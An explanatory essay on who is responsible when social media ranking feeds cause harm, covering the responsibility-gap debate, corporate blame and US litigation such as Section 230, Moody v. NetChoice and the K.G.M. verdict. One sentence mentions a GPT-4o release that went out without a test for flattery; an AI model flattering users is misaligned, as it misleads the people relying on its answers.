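Someone can also owe an explanation without being at fault. Cooper and colleagues use the political scientist Mark Bovens's word "forum" for the people entitled to demand an explanation. An engineer may have to explain a ranking because she is the only person who can, and a director because of his position. The forum for the café could include the mayor's wife, a local newspaper reporter and a government agency.

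The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often confuse responsibility with liability, especially the legal duty to pay for a harm. Under strict liability, someone has to pay even if nobody proves they were at fault. For instance, a quarry operator may have to replace a window that its blasting broke, no matter how careful it was.

Calling a platform an agent doesn't settle who is responsible for what it does. By most tests a dog is an agent and a garden wall isn't, but a passer-by who is bitten by the dog or hit by the falling wall will look for the owner. Whether she blames him will depend on whether he knew the dog was fierce or the wall leaned.

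An agent is not necessarily a suitable target for blame. *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* distinguishes agents in general from moral agents, who have moral duties and are accountable for how they meet them. According to Brey (2014), definitions of a moral agent usually require the ability to reason, judge and act with reference to right and wrong. A feed can pursue the goal of getting more replies very effectively without this ability.

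### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that even if a machine that learns can't be to blame for an outcome, the people behind it sometimes aren't to blame either.

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts, could decide freely and had alternatives.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine can't predict what it will do in a particular situation, because it keeps changing in response to what it encounters.
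3. They often can't supervise it either, because it works too fast or has information that they lack.
4. So they don't have enough control over the machine's particular actions for anyone to hold them responsible for those actions fairly.
5. The machine can't bear the responsibility itself.
6. So nobody is responsible.

Ordinary machines don't raise this problem, because their instructions divide up the responsibility. A man who burns his house down with a candle is responsible, since everyone knows what candles do, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, since candles aren't supposed to. A learning machine has no fixed list of things it is supposed to do. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able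 to prove that average waiting times will fall to a minimum, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait. Mistakes are also part of how such a system learns, since it has to try things to find out what works.

A feed seems to fit the argument well. No engineer could have predicted that posts about paving would reach the top in this town. The software learned from millions of earlier interactions which posts get replies, and no employee could read every post before the software ranked it. Matthias says the designers of learning machines hand over part of their control to the environment. A feed's environment consists largely of people, who change how they write once they see what works.

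But the claim about prediction is much weaker for a feed's overall behaviour than for a single post. Suppose the network operates in 2,000 towns, and each town has a 1 percent chance every summer that false gossip will ruin someone's business. The company can't tell which towns will suffer, but it can expect about 20 cases a summer. Matthias rejects this kind of statistical knowledge as an answer, because knowing that 97 percent of lifts run close to their best doesn't rule out errors. That objection is fair if the question is why one lift failed on one afternoon, but complaints about feeds are usually about a pattern, and the company can make such cases rarer by changing a weight.

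The company also keeps more control over a feed than a manufacturer does over a lift. A lift learns in someone else's building after it leaves the factory, whereas the feed runs on the company's own computers. The company can log every post the feed displays, and its engineers can change the formula for everybody overnight.

Matthias thinks we can't avoid the responsibility gap by giving up learning machines, because simpler programs can't explore planets, control traffic or diagnose illness. But a social network can show posts in order of time. Some users would like that less, and it would hardly work on a service with billions of videos. Still, the managers of the fictional network had this alternative, so they can't defend the ranking as indispensable.

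The remaining responsibility gap is the smaller set of cases in which a company managed the general pattern carefully but someone suffered a harm it could not have foreseen.

### Barriers that hide the people responsible

In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum was worried about cases where somebody is responsible for a harm, but others can't find them or they don't come forward. These differ from the cases Matthias describes, in which he thinks nobody is responsible. Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability for computer systems, and the 2022 paper she wrote with Cooper and colleagues examines how machine learning has changed each one.

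She called the first barrier "many hands". At the fictional network, one team trained the model that predicts replies, another chose the weights, and a third added the penalty for hostile posts. A manager approved the result after a test that none of them had designed. Machine learning involves even more people, because companies often build on general-purpose models trained by other firms. If an outside firm trained the hostility predictor on open insults, that firm may share the blame when the predictor misses insinuations, especially if it never stated what the predictor couldn't do. Cooper and colleagues think such harms are difficult but possible to trace.

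The next barrier is the habit of treating "bugs" as natural hazards. This might have been an obvious excuse in 1996, but it is more plausible for statistical models, since even the best ones make mistakes. Suppose the network's hostility predictor is right about 98 percent of posts, and people write 10 million posts a day. It will be wrong about 200,000 of them, and the company can call each error unavoidable. But somebody decided that 98 percent was good enough, and that no person needed to check the posts most likely to do damage.

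People also use the computer as a scapegoat. Once they have blamed the algorithm, they tend to stop looking for anyone else responsible. Cooper and colleagues add that mathematical guarantees can encourage this. If engineers promise that a system will be wrong at most 2 percent of the time, and it stays within that limit, the errors start to look like a property of the system rather than the result of anyone's decision.

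The last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim strong rights over their products but disclaim liability for what the products do. The mayor's wife would need the network's logs to show that the ranking harmed her café, but the company owns them. The terms she accepted when she joined also disclaim the company's liability for what its users write. Cooper and colleagues report that suppliers of such systems have refused independent audits, citing trade secrecy.

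They think these barriers come from how companies produce and use software, not from the nature of software, so people can lower them. They cite research on discrimination as evidence. Many computer scientists developed methods to reduce models' unfair treatment of some groups, rather than dismissing it as an unavoidable error, and began to expect other developers to do the same. It is encouraging that these researchers didn't accept the harm as inevitable, but their expectations don't oblige a company to answer to anyone it has harmed.

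### Can software be accountable without being responsible?

One philosophical response to the gap is to lower the standard for being a moral agent. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argue that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. It has to respond to its surroundings and be able to change both its state without a prompt and the rules by which it does so. Whether it meets these conditions depends on which of its features we choose to observe. It is morally good if all its actions stay within a chosen threshold, and evil if any of them crosses it.

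For a feed, the threshold might be that it never shows an unsupported accusation against a named person to more than 1,000 people. A feed that does so even once would count as evil in this technical sense. It could then be accountable without being responsible, in that people could correct, restrict or switch it off without first working out who was to blame, much as they might muzzle a dog.

The feed can't explain itself to the mayor's wife, accept that it was wrong or make amends, all of which accountability normally requires. *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* treats accountability for one's behaviour as part of the concept of moral agency, so on that view a moral agent with no responsibility is close to a contradiction. We can also set thresholds for things without calling them moral agents, as engineers do when they close a bridge that sways too much.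 Floridi and Sanders are right that we needn't assign blame before correcting a system, but this doesn't depend on their broader use of the word "moral".

### Can the company be to blame?

A company is a better candidate. *Group Responsibility* (List 2019) sets three conditions for holding an entity responsible. It must be able to make moral judgements about its choices and act on them, have the information needed for those judgements or reasonable access to it, and have enough freedom and control to choose. The fictional company can meet all three. Its directors can discuss whether it is wrong to spread gossip, its staff can check what is at the top of people's feeds, and its engineers can change the formula.

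List uses the 1987 sinking of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which killed almost two hundred people, to show what we lose if we can blame only individuals. An inquiry found that the operating company was sloppy at every level, but nobody bore legal responsibility in proportion to the disaster. If the company itself could be blamed, its general sloppiness would be grounds for blaming it, even if each employee's part was small.

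List accepts that sometimes nobody is to blame. He imagines a freak stampede in a town centre, where people get hurt although no pedestrian, police officer or official did anything wrong. The crowd is too disorganised to be responsible, and List suggests that "responsibility gap" may be the wrong name for such a case, because there is no responsibility to assign. He also warns against arguing that companies must be responsible just because gaps would be undesirable, since morality may have such gaps anyway.

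The best reply to List is that a careful search will usually find individuals to blame. If nobody at the ferry company checked its safety standards, the directors were at fault for not assigning someone to do it. But this search can fail when poor procedures have built up over twenty years under directors who have since left and who each made only a small mistake. In that case, it makes sense to blame the company as well. The drawback is that a fine comes out of the shareholders' money, while the people who made the decisions may keep their bonuses. List's view allows us to blame both the company and the people in it, so we can respond to this drawback by looking for individuals too, without excusing the company.

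It doesn't follow that software can bear responsibility the way a company can. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, argue that the differences between companies and AI agents make corporate responsibility the wrong model for AI. One relevant difference is that people inside a company can understand the café owner's complaint.

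### Does talk of agency protect the people in charge?

Critics including Deborah Johnson, Mario Verdicchio and Joanna Bryson think that talk of machine agency shields the people who build and run machines. Nissenbaum likened blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, because the bullet plays an active part in the death but intends nothing. Cooper and colleagues extend the criticism to the popular phrase "accountable algorithms", because it directs attention to the technology and away from its developers, owners and operators.

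This is a good objection when a manager says "the algorithm decided" to end a conversation. But a manager can avoid blame just as easily by denying that the software does anything. "We only show people what they respond to" implies that the feed just reflects users' choices, which puts the blame on them. Cooper and colleagues describe a similar tactic, in which manufacturers blame users for misusing a confusing system. They cite Tesla's response to accidents involving its Autopilot driving feature. Saying that the feed pursues replies can even help the mayor's wife, because it leads her to ask who set that goal.

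### Is there a gap at all?

Other philosophers, including Daniel Tigard, deny that learning machines create a responsibility gap. They point out that people hold one another responsible by demanding reasons, apologies, repairs and changes, as well as by blaming. Even when nobody deserves blame, somebody can usually meet one of these other demands. The company can explain how the posts spread, apologise to the mayor's wife and change the formula.

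The reply is that an explanation of the ranking is useful but doesn't tell her who wronged her, which may be what she asked. The disagreement is therefore partly about what "gap" means. If it means that nobody is to blame, some gaps exist, though List would say that a case with no wrongdoing leaves nothing to fill. If it means that nobody owes the victim anything, gaps on platforms must be very rare, because some company is always running the system.

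### Three versions of the same summer

How much these positions differ in practice depends on what the company knew. In one version of the story, the managers learn from a report in April that insinuations about local people are rising to the top, and that halving the weight on replies would push most of the insinuations down. The managers keep the weight at 10 because they don't want to lose the replies.

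In another version, nobody writes a report because nobody asks for one. The engineers penalised hostile wording in January and never checked whether writers had changed their style, although people have been getting round such filters for decades. Anyone who had read a few hundred of the top posts would have noticed the change.

In the last version, the company has already halved the weight, and its staff read a sample of top posts every week. But people in this town start posting photographs of paving stones without captions, which look ordinary to anyone from elsewhere. Friends reply with jokes, which the town takes as proof. The company stops promoting the photographs the day after the mayor's wife complains, but by then she has lost her customers.

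| Position | The managers knew | Nobody looked | Nobody could have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning machines leave a gap | No gap, because the managers had control | A gap for particular posts, though the company may answer for how it ran the feed | A gap |
| Software can be a moral agent | The feed crossed the threshold and needs correcting | The same | The same |
| Companies can be to blame | The company is to blame, and so are the managers | The company is to blame, because it could easily have found out | Nobody is to blame, as in the stampede |
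| Talk of agency shields people | Blame the managers, not the feed | Blame whoever should have looked | Don't blame the feed for want of anyone else |
| There is no gap | The managers are to blame | The company is to blame for not looking | The company still owes an explanation and a remedy |

When the managers knew, they are to blame on nearly every position, and the company owes the mayor's wife an explanation and compensation. If the internal documents are accurate, Facebook in 2020 was close to this case, because Mark Zuckerberg knew of a remedy and limited it to protect a metric. Not everyone at such a company is equally to blame, since the data scientists who proposed the remedy, for example, did what they could.

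The version in which nobody looked is harder for Matthias. He says control requires knowledge, but the managers lacked that knowledge because they hadn't checked, and checking was under their control. One rough way to judge whether they were careless is to compare the cost of checking with the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose that reading a sample of posts costs £2,000 a month and would prevent a £20,000 loss once every four months. It would save £5,000 a month on average, so the managers should have paid for it. If such losses happened only once every two years, the saving would be about £830 a month, and failing to check would be easier to defend.

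This comparison leaves out harms that are hard to price, such as damage to the mayor's reputation. Hindsight can also distort it, because almost any disaster seems foreseeable afterwards. A fairer standard is what a competent team would have checked at the time, and that standard rises as companies learn from one another's mistakes. This standard applies to OpenAI's release of GPT-4o without a test for flattery.

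The company is not to blame in the case of the paving stones, because it took reasonable care and acted quickly. It still owes an explanation, partly because nobody else has the records, and partly because people can't tell an unforeseeable harm from a careless one until they have seen them. After the first complaint, the company knows that a town can turn an innocent picture into an accusation, so it will be at fault if it ignores the next complaint.

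Who should pay for the café's loss is more disputed. Matthias notes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society often spreads the cost through taxes and insurance. Cooper and colleagues prefer strict liability for a range of harms with many contributors, so that the "bad luck" falls on whoever is best placed to prevent the harm and not on the victims. That gives companies a reason to take extraordinary care, but it supports liability less directly here, because we are assuming that no amount of care would have prevented the loss. A better argument in this case is that the company earned money from the replies and could spread occasional £20,000 losses over all its income, while the café would have to cover the loss from its own.

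### Choosing to run something nobody can steer

A critic might say that the company was at fault even in the paving-stone version, because it chose to run a system it couldn't steer. Someone who keeps a tiger can't excuse himself by saying that tigers are unpredictable. Matthias allows for something similar in a footnote, where he says that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift if it didn't properly advertise the dangers. But he adds that there may have been no safer system to sell.

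The critic is right that running the feed is a choice. Managers make that choice again every day, since they could return to a chronological list by the evening. A company that can't control what its feed promotes can still stop using it, and is responsible for how quickly it does so.

But unpredictability alone can't make the choice wrong. Parents can't control how their children will behave as adults, and we don't blame them for every crime those children commit. Newspapers print readers' letters without knowing what quarrels will follow. Whether it is wrong to start something unpredictable depends on how much harm it is likely to do, how much good it does, whether there was a safer way, and whether the people at risk agreed to it. The keeper of the tiger does badly on all four. A feed may do well on some of them, but it also puts people at risk who haven't agreed to it, since the mayor's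 wife would have lost her customers even if she had never opened an account.

A company's decision to run a system can justify blaming it for taking an unreasonable risk, but that decision doesn't show that anyone is to blame for the particular harm that followed. Suppose two companies run identical feeds with identical safeguards, and only one feed ruins a café. The companies made the same choice and took the same risk, so it is hard to see why one should deserve more blame than the other, even though only one has a victim to compensate.

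### Users, engineers, managers and investors

A company may say that users made the feed what it is, because they supply the posts and their behaviour trains the software. This is partly true as a claim about causes. The 300 people in the town did more to spread the story than anyone at the company, and the model would have nothing to learn from without users' replies.

Their share of the blame is much smaller, and it varies. Someone who starts a rumour she knows to be false is fully to blame for doing so, whatever the ranking does with it. Someone who writes "makes you wonder" has been a little unkind. The neighbour who defended the mayor deserves no blame, although her comment had the same effect on the score as the unkind one. None of them knew the weight on replies or could have changed it. Nor is blame a fixed amount to be divided equally among the 300. If two people push a car off a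 cliff together, each is to blame for the whole car. If 300 people each do something harmless, there is no blame to add together.

Companies sometimes argue that users have in effect chosen the result, because their behaviour shows what they want. But *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2025) argues that behaviour is a poor guide to the desires people endorse on reflection. A woman who replies to gossip at midnight hasn't consented to a feed full of it, and she can't consent on behalf of the café.

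Users carry more responsibility when they understand the system and exploit it. The political parties that told Facebook's researchers how they had adapted to its ranking knew what they were doing. A party that posts attacks because attacks get replies can't blame the formula for them, even if the formula is the reason they work.

Employees who know about a problem often lack the authority to fix it. Engineers, for example, may be the first to notice that insinuations are doing well, but can't always change the weight. An engineer who reports the problem to her manager has probably done her part. One who notices it and says nothing shares the blame, and one who hides it from the managers may deserve more blame than they do. Managers can change the weight, so they carry the largest share if they knew of the harm or decided that nobody needed to look for it.

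Investors differ even more. Someone whose pension fund owns a few shares in the network has no real say in its ranking, while a founder with most of the votes can change it whenever he likes. But small investors share in the profits, which is a reason for them to bear some of the cost without any of the blame. If the company compensates the mayor's wife, some of her £20,000 comes indirectly from them.

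## How courts and regulators hold platforms to account

Suppose the mayor's wife sues the fictional network in an American court for her lost trade. The lawyers will argue about what the company did, whether that caused her loss, and whether the company has immunity. The judge won't have to decide whether the feed has goals, or whether learning machines leave a moral responsibility gap, because the company made and runs the feed, and the law already treats a company as a person that can own property, sign contracts and pay damages.

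The immunity comes first, because it can end a case before anyone sees the company's documents. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, no online service can be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides. Congress passed it after a state court held that a message board's provider could be liable for its users' defamatory posts. The mayor's wife can therefore sue the people who wrote the insinuations, but not the network for carrying them.

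She could reply that her complaint is about the company's own part in spreading the posts. Some 300 people wrote about her husband, but the company gave replies a weight of 10, which helped their posts reach so much of the town. Whether this argument works depends partly on where she sues, because the federal appeals courts disagree and most of them set precedent for only one region. According to Mondaq's *Can An Algorithm Commit A Tort?*, a legal briefing from October 2026, the Fourth and Ninth Circuits treat recommending as part of publishing, and therefore as immune. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, has held that some recommendations are the company's own conduct.

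M.P. v. Meta, a Fourth Circuit case, concerned a mass shooter whom Facebook's recommendations had allegedly radicalised. The judges accepted that Facebook directs harmful posts to receptive users to maximise its profits, but they still ruled for the company. They reasoned that recommending a group to someone is an editorial act, and that Facebook had merely "chosen to automate much of its editorial decision-making". If the immunity was too broad, they said, Congress would have to narrow it. On this view, the mayor's wife would lose at once, because giving weight to replies is just an automatic way of deciding which posts go first.

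### Infrastructure, editing or speech

The Supreme Court hasn't settled the disagreement, and it has described recommender systems in two quite different ways.

In Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), relatives of a man killed in an attack on an Istanbul nightclub argued that Twitter, Facebook and Google had helped ISIS by hosting and recommending its videos. The US Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. In a passage quoted by theSkimm, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the recommendation algorithms were "merely part of that infrastructure" through which everything on the platforms passes. He added that they appeared "agnostic as to the nature of the content", matching any video, including those from ISIS, with the users most likely to watch it.

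The families had sued for aiding and abetting, which requires someone to assist a wrongful act knowingly and substantially. Software that finds an audience for ISIS in the same way as it finds one for cookery lessons is weak evidence that its owners knowingly helped ISIS. Carrier Management (2023), an insurance trade publication, pointed out that companies might also use the word "agnostic" to defend themselves in lawsuits about addiction. It would help them less there, because software can treat every subject alike and still be very good at keeping people watching, which is what the plaintiffs in an addiction case are complaining about.

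Thomas also limited his description to the algorithms "as presented here". Amy Howe's *Supreme Court rules Twitter not liable for ISIS content* (2023) quotes the Court's warning that cases with different allegations and records "may lead to different conclusions". A companion case, Gonzalez v. Google, raised the question of whether Section 230 covers recommendations, but the justices sent the case back to the lower court without answering it.

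A year later, in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how platforms could remove or demote posts. The Court returned both cases to the lower courts for further analysis, but a majority explained how it thought the First Amendment, which limits the government's power over speech, applies to feeds. It wrote that platforms "shape other parties' expression into their own curated speech products" by choosing, ranking and labelling posts. On this description, a feed resembles an anthology, whose editor expresses something by what she includes even if she wrote none of it.

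This was awkward for anyone who had relied on Taamneh's description of platforms as "passive" and "agnostic". The two states had argued that platforms were like telephone companies, open to everyone, so the government could require them to carry messages they disliked. Lawfare observed that Taamneh's description seemed to fit that argument. The companies had benefited from looking like infrastructure when a family sued them and like editors when a state tried to regulate them. The two claims are consistent, since a newspaper can edit its letters page without knowingly helping every correspondent. But the more the companies emphasise their editing, the harder it is for them to attribute the result to someone else.

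The majority in Moody did not rule on algorithms that "respond solely to how users act online", as Hogan Lovells' *Online speech showdown six takeaways from Moody v. NetChoice* notes. Tom McBrien of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaigning organisation, reads the opinion narrowly in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* (2024). He thinks it protects curation that enforces a platform's content guidelines, and he expects companies to have to prove that anything else they do is expressive.

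This line may be hard to draw for the fictional network's formula, which rewards predicted replies and penalises predicted hostility. The penalty reflects a judgement about what deserves attention, so it looks like the editing that the majority wanted to protect. The reward promotes whatever gets replies, whether that is a question about tomatoes or a slur. The company could say that it values conversation and that a person chose the weight of 10. Its opponents could answer that nobody reading the feed would receive any message from that number. Even a judge who agreed with the opponents would face a single score that combines both terms, and she couldn't regulate one without affecting what the other does.

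### The Blackout Challenge

Nylah Anderson was ten when TikTok's "For You" feed showed her a video of the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. She tried it and died. Her mother sued, alleging that TikTok knew its software was sending these videos to children and that several children had already died. A lower court dismissed the case under Section 230. In August 2024, the Third Circuit's *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) revived it, by combining Section 230 with what the Supreme Court had just said in Moody:

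1. Section 230 protects a company only from claims about information that somebody else provided.
2. According to Moody, a company that curates posts with an expressive algorithm is itself engaged in expression.
3. TikTok's algorithm chose this video for Nylah's feed, so the recommendation was TikTok's "own expressive activity".
4. The mother's claim is about that recommendation, so Section 230 doesn't bar it.

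Two facts made the third step easier. TikTok had conceded that the complaint described an algorithm indistinguishable from those in Moody, so the judges didn't have to decide how to treat software that only responds to users' behaviour. Nylah also hadn't searched for the video. The judges said that if she had, TikTok might have looked more like a "repository" of other people's videos than a promoter of them.

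Truth on the Market's *Between a TikTok and a Hard Place* (2024) objects that the Moody majority never called curation "first-party speech". The First Amendment can protect a feed as expression even if the feed consists of information provided by others, which is all Section 230 requires. The statute's definitions include software that picks, chooses and organises content among the services it covers, so Congress seems to have expected immune companies to arrange some content. This is a strong objection to the Third Circuit's reasoning, but the result has more defenders. McBrien (2024), in *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*, doubts the court's reasoning but agrees that Section 230 shouldn't block a claim about TikTok's own design.

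Oddly, that route would also make it easier to sue a company that penalises hostile posts than one that makes no such effort. If a company loses its immunity by expressing something, the fictional network puts its immunity at risk by penalising those posts, while a competitor that ranks purely by predicted minutes can say that it expresses nothing and only passes on other people's videos.

Judge Paul Matey, who agreed with part of the result, proposed a different test. He would keep the immunity for hosting videos but not for "knowing distribution and targeted recommendation" of videos that a company knows could be harmful. Under his test, it would matter a great deal to the mayor's wife whether the managers had read a report in April. A company could therefore lower its risk of liability by never ordering the report, a problem that also arises in the arguments about manipulation and blame.

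The ruling let the mother's lawsuit continue. At that stage judges assume the allegations are true, so the court did not decide whether TikTok had caused Nylah's death.

### When a design is negligent

Other plaintiffs have tried to avoid the subject of content by suing for negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take the care that a reasonable person or company would take. Lawyers for young people have argued that a company can be negligent in designing an app, just as a manufacturer can be in designing a ladder. They focus on features such as autoplay and infinite scroll (a feed with no last page), which work the same way whatever the videos contain.

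The first such case to reach a jury ended in Los Angeles in March 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman whom the court called K.G.M., said that a childhood addiction to social media had damaged her mental health. As ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports, the jury found that negligence by Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share of the total is $4.2 million and Google's is $1.8 million.

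The trial judge refused in June to set the verdict aside or order a new trial, and both companies have appealed. Throughout the five weeks, their lawyers objected that some of the evidence concerned content, which Section 230 protects, and an appeals court may agree. YouTube also argued that it isn't a social media platform, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The jurors evidently didn't think this excused it. A negligence claim depends on what a product does to its users, and autoplay works the same way on a video library as on a social network.

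Most of the later cases have ended without a verdict. The table shows where the cases stood in late November 2026, based mainly on a Reuters overview in the Cyprus Mail and later court reports.

| Case | Outcome | What it decides about ranking |
|---|---|---|
| K.G.M., Los Angeles | Meta and Google negligent, $6 million in total, both appealing | The jury faulted the design of the apps, not a ranking formula |
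| School district in eastern Kentucky | The companies settled before the June trial, for $27 million | Nothing |
| Nearly all US states against Meta | Meta settled in August and agreed to limit how teenagers use its apps | Nothing, as no court ruled on the claims |
| S.J. and K.D.B., Los Angeles | All four companies settled, the last of them during jury selection | Nothing |
| New Mexico against Meta, first lawsuit | More than $940 million; Meta says it will appeal | Nothing: it concerned a failure to protect young users from sexual exploitation |
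| New Mexico against Meta, second lawsuit | $25 billion in penalties; Meta says it will appeal | Nothing: it concerned misleading statements to users |

Meta's settlement with the states is the largest of these agreements. Reuters puts it at up to $18 billion over ten years, $5 billion of which depends on YouTube, TikTok and Snap reaching similar agreements. Kanefield, Kron and Craghan (2026), writing for the legal news service Law360, give a total of $17.1 billion. Florida and New Mexico did not join the settlement.

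The trial of S.J. and K.D.B.'s claims would have been the second of its kind in Los Angeles. The two teenagers said they had started using YouTube as early as age three. TikTok and YouTube settled with both before the trial began. The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* reports that Meta settled with S.J. just before the trial and with K.D.B. after jury selection had started in late October. That left Snap, whose chief executive had been due to testify. *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (Novak Jones, 2026) reports that Snap then settled too, and that the next test cases are due in March.

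Such settlements are poor evidence of what the law requires. A company may settle because it expects to lose, because a trial would make its internal messages public, or because thousands of other plaintiffs are waiting to see what a jury does. But settlements can still change a platform's design. The limits Meta accepted for teenagers take effect even though no judge has decided whether the old design was negligent.

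### Did the design cause the harm?

After the March verdict, Meta said that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". This is the most common form of the causation objection, and it is partly right, because depression has many causes and nobody can observe how a particular girl would have fared without Instagram.

Even good statistics may not help an individual plaintiff much. Suppose that 15 percent of heavy users become depressed, compared with 10 percent of lighter users who are similar in every other way, and that heavy use never protects anyone. (The figures are invented.) Of every 15 depressed heavy users, 10 would have become depressed anyway, so the chance that heavy use made the difference for any one of them is

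(15 − 10) / 15 = 1/3

A civil court normally requires a plaintiff to show that her claim is more likely true than not, so a one-in-three chance that the platform caused her depression isn't enough. Yet the same figures mean 50,000 extra cases of depression among a million heavy users. A platform can therefore cause widespread harm even though hardly any of the victims could prove their case from the statistics.

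Plaintiffs therefore rely on evidence about themselves, such as when their symptoms began, how they used the app at night and what happened when they stopped. On causation, the Los Angeles jury only had to find that the apps were a "substantial factor", which can be one of several causes and needn't be the main one. Meta's statement would be a good answer to the claim that Instagram alone explains a teenager's depression, but K.G.M. didn't need to show that.

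Mike Masnick, who edits the technology blog Techdirt, goes further than Meta and argues that the science doesn't support claims of social media addiction. The experiment by Allcott and colleagues partly supports him, since adults paid to cut down felt only slightly better. But many of the participants used the apps more than they wanted to, which counts against his argument. And an experiment that measures the average effect on adults over a few weeks couldn't detect serious harm to a minority of children over ten years.

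Causation is even harder to prove when another person's choice comes between the platform and the victim. In May 2022 a white gunman killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Survivors and relatives of the dead sued several companies, alleging that addictive products had helped to radicalise him. On 23 November 2026, New York's highest court dismissed the claims by four votes to three. The Associated Press's *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the killings weren't a "natural and foreseeable consequence" of how the companies had designed their platforms.

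Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, points to a footnote that limits the decision to cases in which the design allegedly harmed the shooter rather than the plaintiffs directly. Judge Caitlin Halligan, whose vote decided the case, wrote that she had "little doubt" that a plaintiff could adequately connect a platform's design with damage to young users' mental health. But she wouldn't extend this reasoning to a massacre that the gunman had planned in detail. She thought liability would have almost no limit if a correlation between using an app and committing a harmful act were enough.

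John Elmore, a lawyer for several of the families, replied that on this reasoning the gunman could sue over his own addiction while the people he shot could not. WXXI News' *Appeals court upholds dismissal of social media claims* (2026) also quotes Judge Jenny Rivera's dissent, in which she wrote that no law required the court to "slam the courthouse door". The distinction has a basis, uncomfortable as Elmore's comparison is, because a company that makes an app hard to put down can expect some users to lose sleep but can hardly expect one to plan a massacre. But whether a particular company could have expected it is a question of fact, and the dissenters wanted the families to have a chance to find out.

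Halligan raised the further difficulty that the complaints depended on what the gunman had read as well as on how the apps delivered it. This affects the addiction cases too. An endless feed hooks people only if its content interests them, so a company can argue that the content causes the harm and that Section 230 therefore protects the company. The plaintiffs can answer that a feed that plays videos continuously may affect people differently from one that stops after each video, even if the videos are identical, and that this difference is due to the design alone. This is a good answer when a user complains about losing her evenings, but a weaker one when she complains about being shown videos that made her hate her body, because the same ranking would not have caused that harm if it had shown her guitar videos.

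Both distinctions would probably count against the mayor's wife. Her loss depends entirely on what the posts said, and it came about through other people, first those who wrote the posts and then the customers who stayed away. In her favour, gossip leads to lost trade much more predictably than scrolling leads to murder.

### Intention or reasonable care

Negligence doesn't require intent to harm, but other legal claims depend on a state of mind. The families in Taamneh had to show that the companies knowingly helped ISIS. If the mayor sued for libel in the United States, he would have to prove, as a public official, that whoever made the accusation knew it was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. When software makes the decision, it may be that no one had the required state of mind. Legal scholars have proposed two ways to deal with this.

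American courts usually attribute to a company what its employees do and know in the course of their work. If the company replaces those employees with software, there seems to be no knowledge to attribute to it, and so no liability. In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), Mihailis Diamantis argues that a company that relies on an algorithm as it would on an employee's judgement should have to answer for it as part of its own mind. He borrows the idea from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who held that a forgetful man's notebook can be part of his mind if he relies on it as others rely on memory.

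In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin assume that AI systems don't have intentions in the way people do. They warn that if liability requires intention, companies could escape it by using AI. They propose judging an AI system's conduct by objective standards, for example by asking whether it was reasonably careful, or by presuming that an actor intends the foreseeable results of what it does. The people and companies that design and use the system would then answer for its conduct, much as an employer answers for a risky employee.

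Diamantis's approach is hard to apply to the café case. We could attribute the software's predictions about replies and hostility to the company, but the software made no predictions about whether the mayor took bribes or what would happen to his wife's business, so there is no knowledge of the harm to attribute. The approach would work better if the software did predict something harmful, for example if a notification system estimated which users were trying to stay away and sent them more messages.

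Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, a jury would only need to decide whether a reasonable company would have left the weight at 10 without reading the top posts. It would not need a theory of what the software knew. This is more practical, and it is roughly what the Los Angeles jury did. It also fits the fact that often no person or software had represented a ranking's harmful effect in advance.

But an objective standard treats a careless company much like one that knew what it was doing, and most people think the second is worse. The law preserves some of this distinction through punitive damages. In California, a plaintiff suing for negligence can get them only by showing something worse than carelessness, such as malice or a conscious disregard for safety, and they made up half of K.G.M.'s award. Evidence of what managers knew therefore still affects how much a company pays. For claims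 that require knowledge, such as aiding terrorism, a purely objective standard would change the offence as well as make it easier to prove. Diamantis's argument is stronger there, if the software does contain that knowledge.

### The free-speech objection

Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Apply Equally To Algorithmic Recommendations* (2026) argues that any service with more posts than a person can read has to put some of them first, so a law that protects hosting but not recommending would protect very little. Defenders of Section 230's immunity often make this argument.

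The Center for Democracy & Technology, a group that campaigns for free expression online, welcomed the Buffalo decision for a related reason. As WXXI News reports, it thinks that liability for recommendations would push companies to censor their users. Some arithmetic shows why. Say that one in every 10,000 posts about depression leads to a lawsuit that costs the company $50,000. Each such post then carries an expected cost of $5, far more than it could earn in advertising. The company can't tell which post will be the expensive one, so its cheapest course is to bury all 10,000, including those in which people describe how they recovered. (The numbers are invented, but newspapers and booksellers face the same incentive.)

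This is a serious objection to making companies pay whenever a recommended post leads to harm. It has less force against rules that regulate a platform's features regardless of what posts say. A company can switch off autoplay for children without suppressing any opinion, and a duty of reasonable care doesn't make it liable for every bad outcome. Defenders of free speech can reply that no rule about ranking is entirely neutral. If a law prevents a platform from ranking posts by viewing time, the audiences for long documentaries and short jokes will change, and a government could choose the rule with that in mind.

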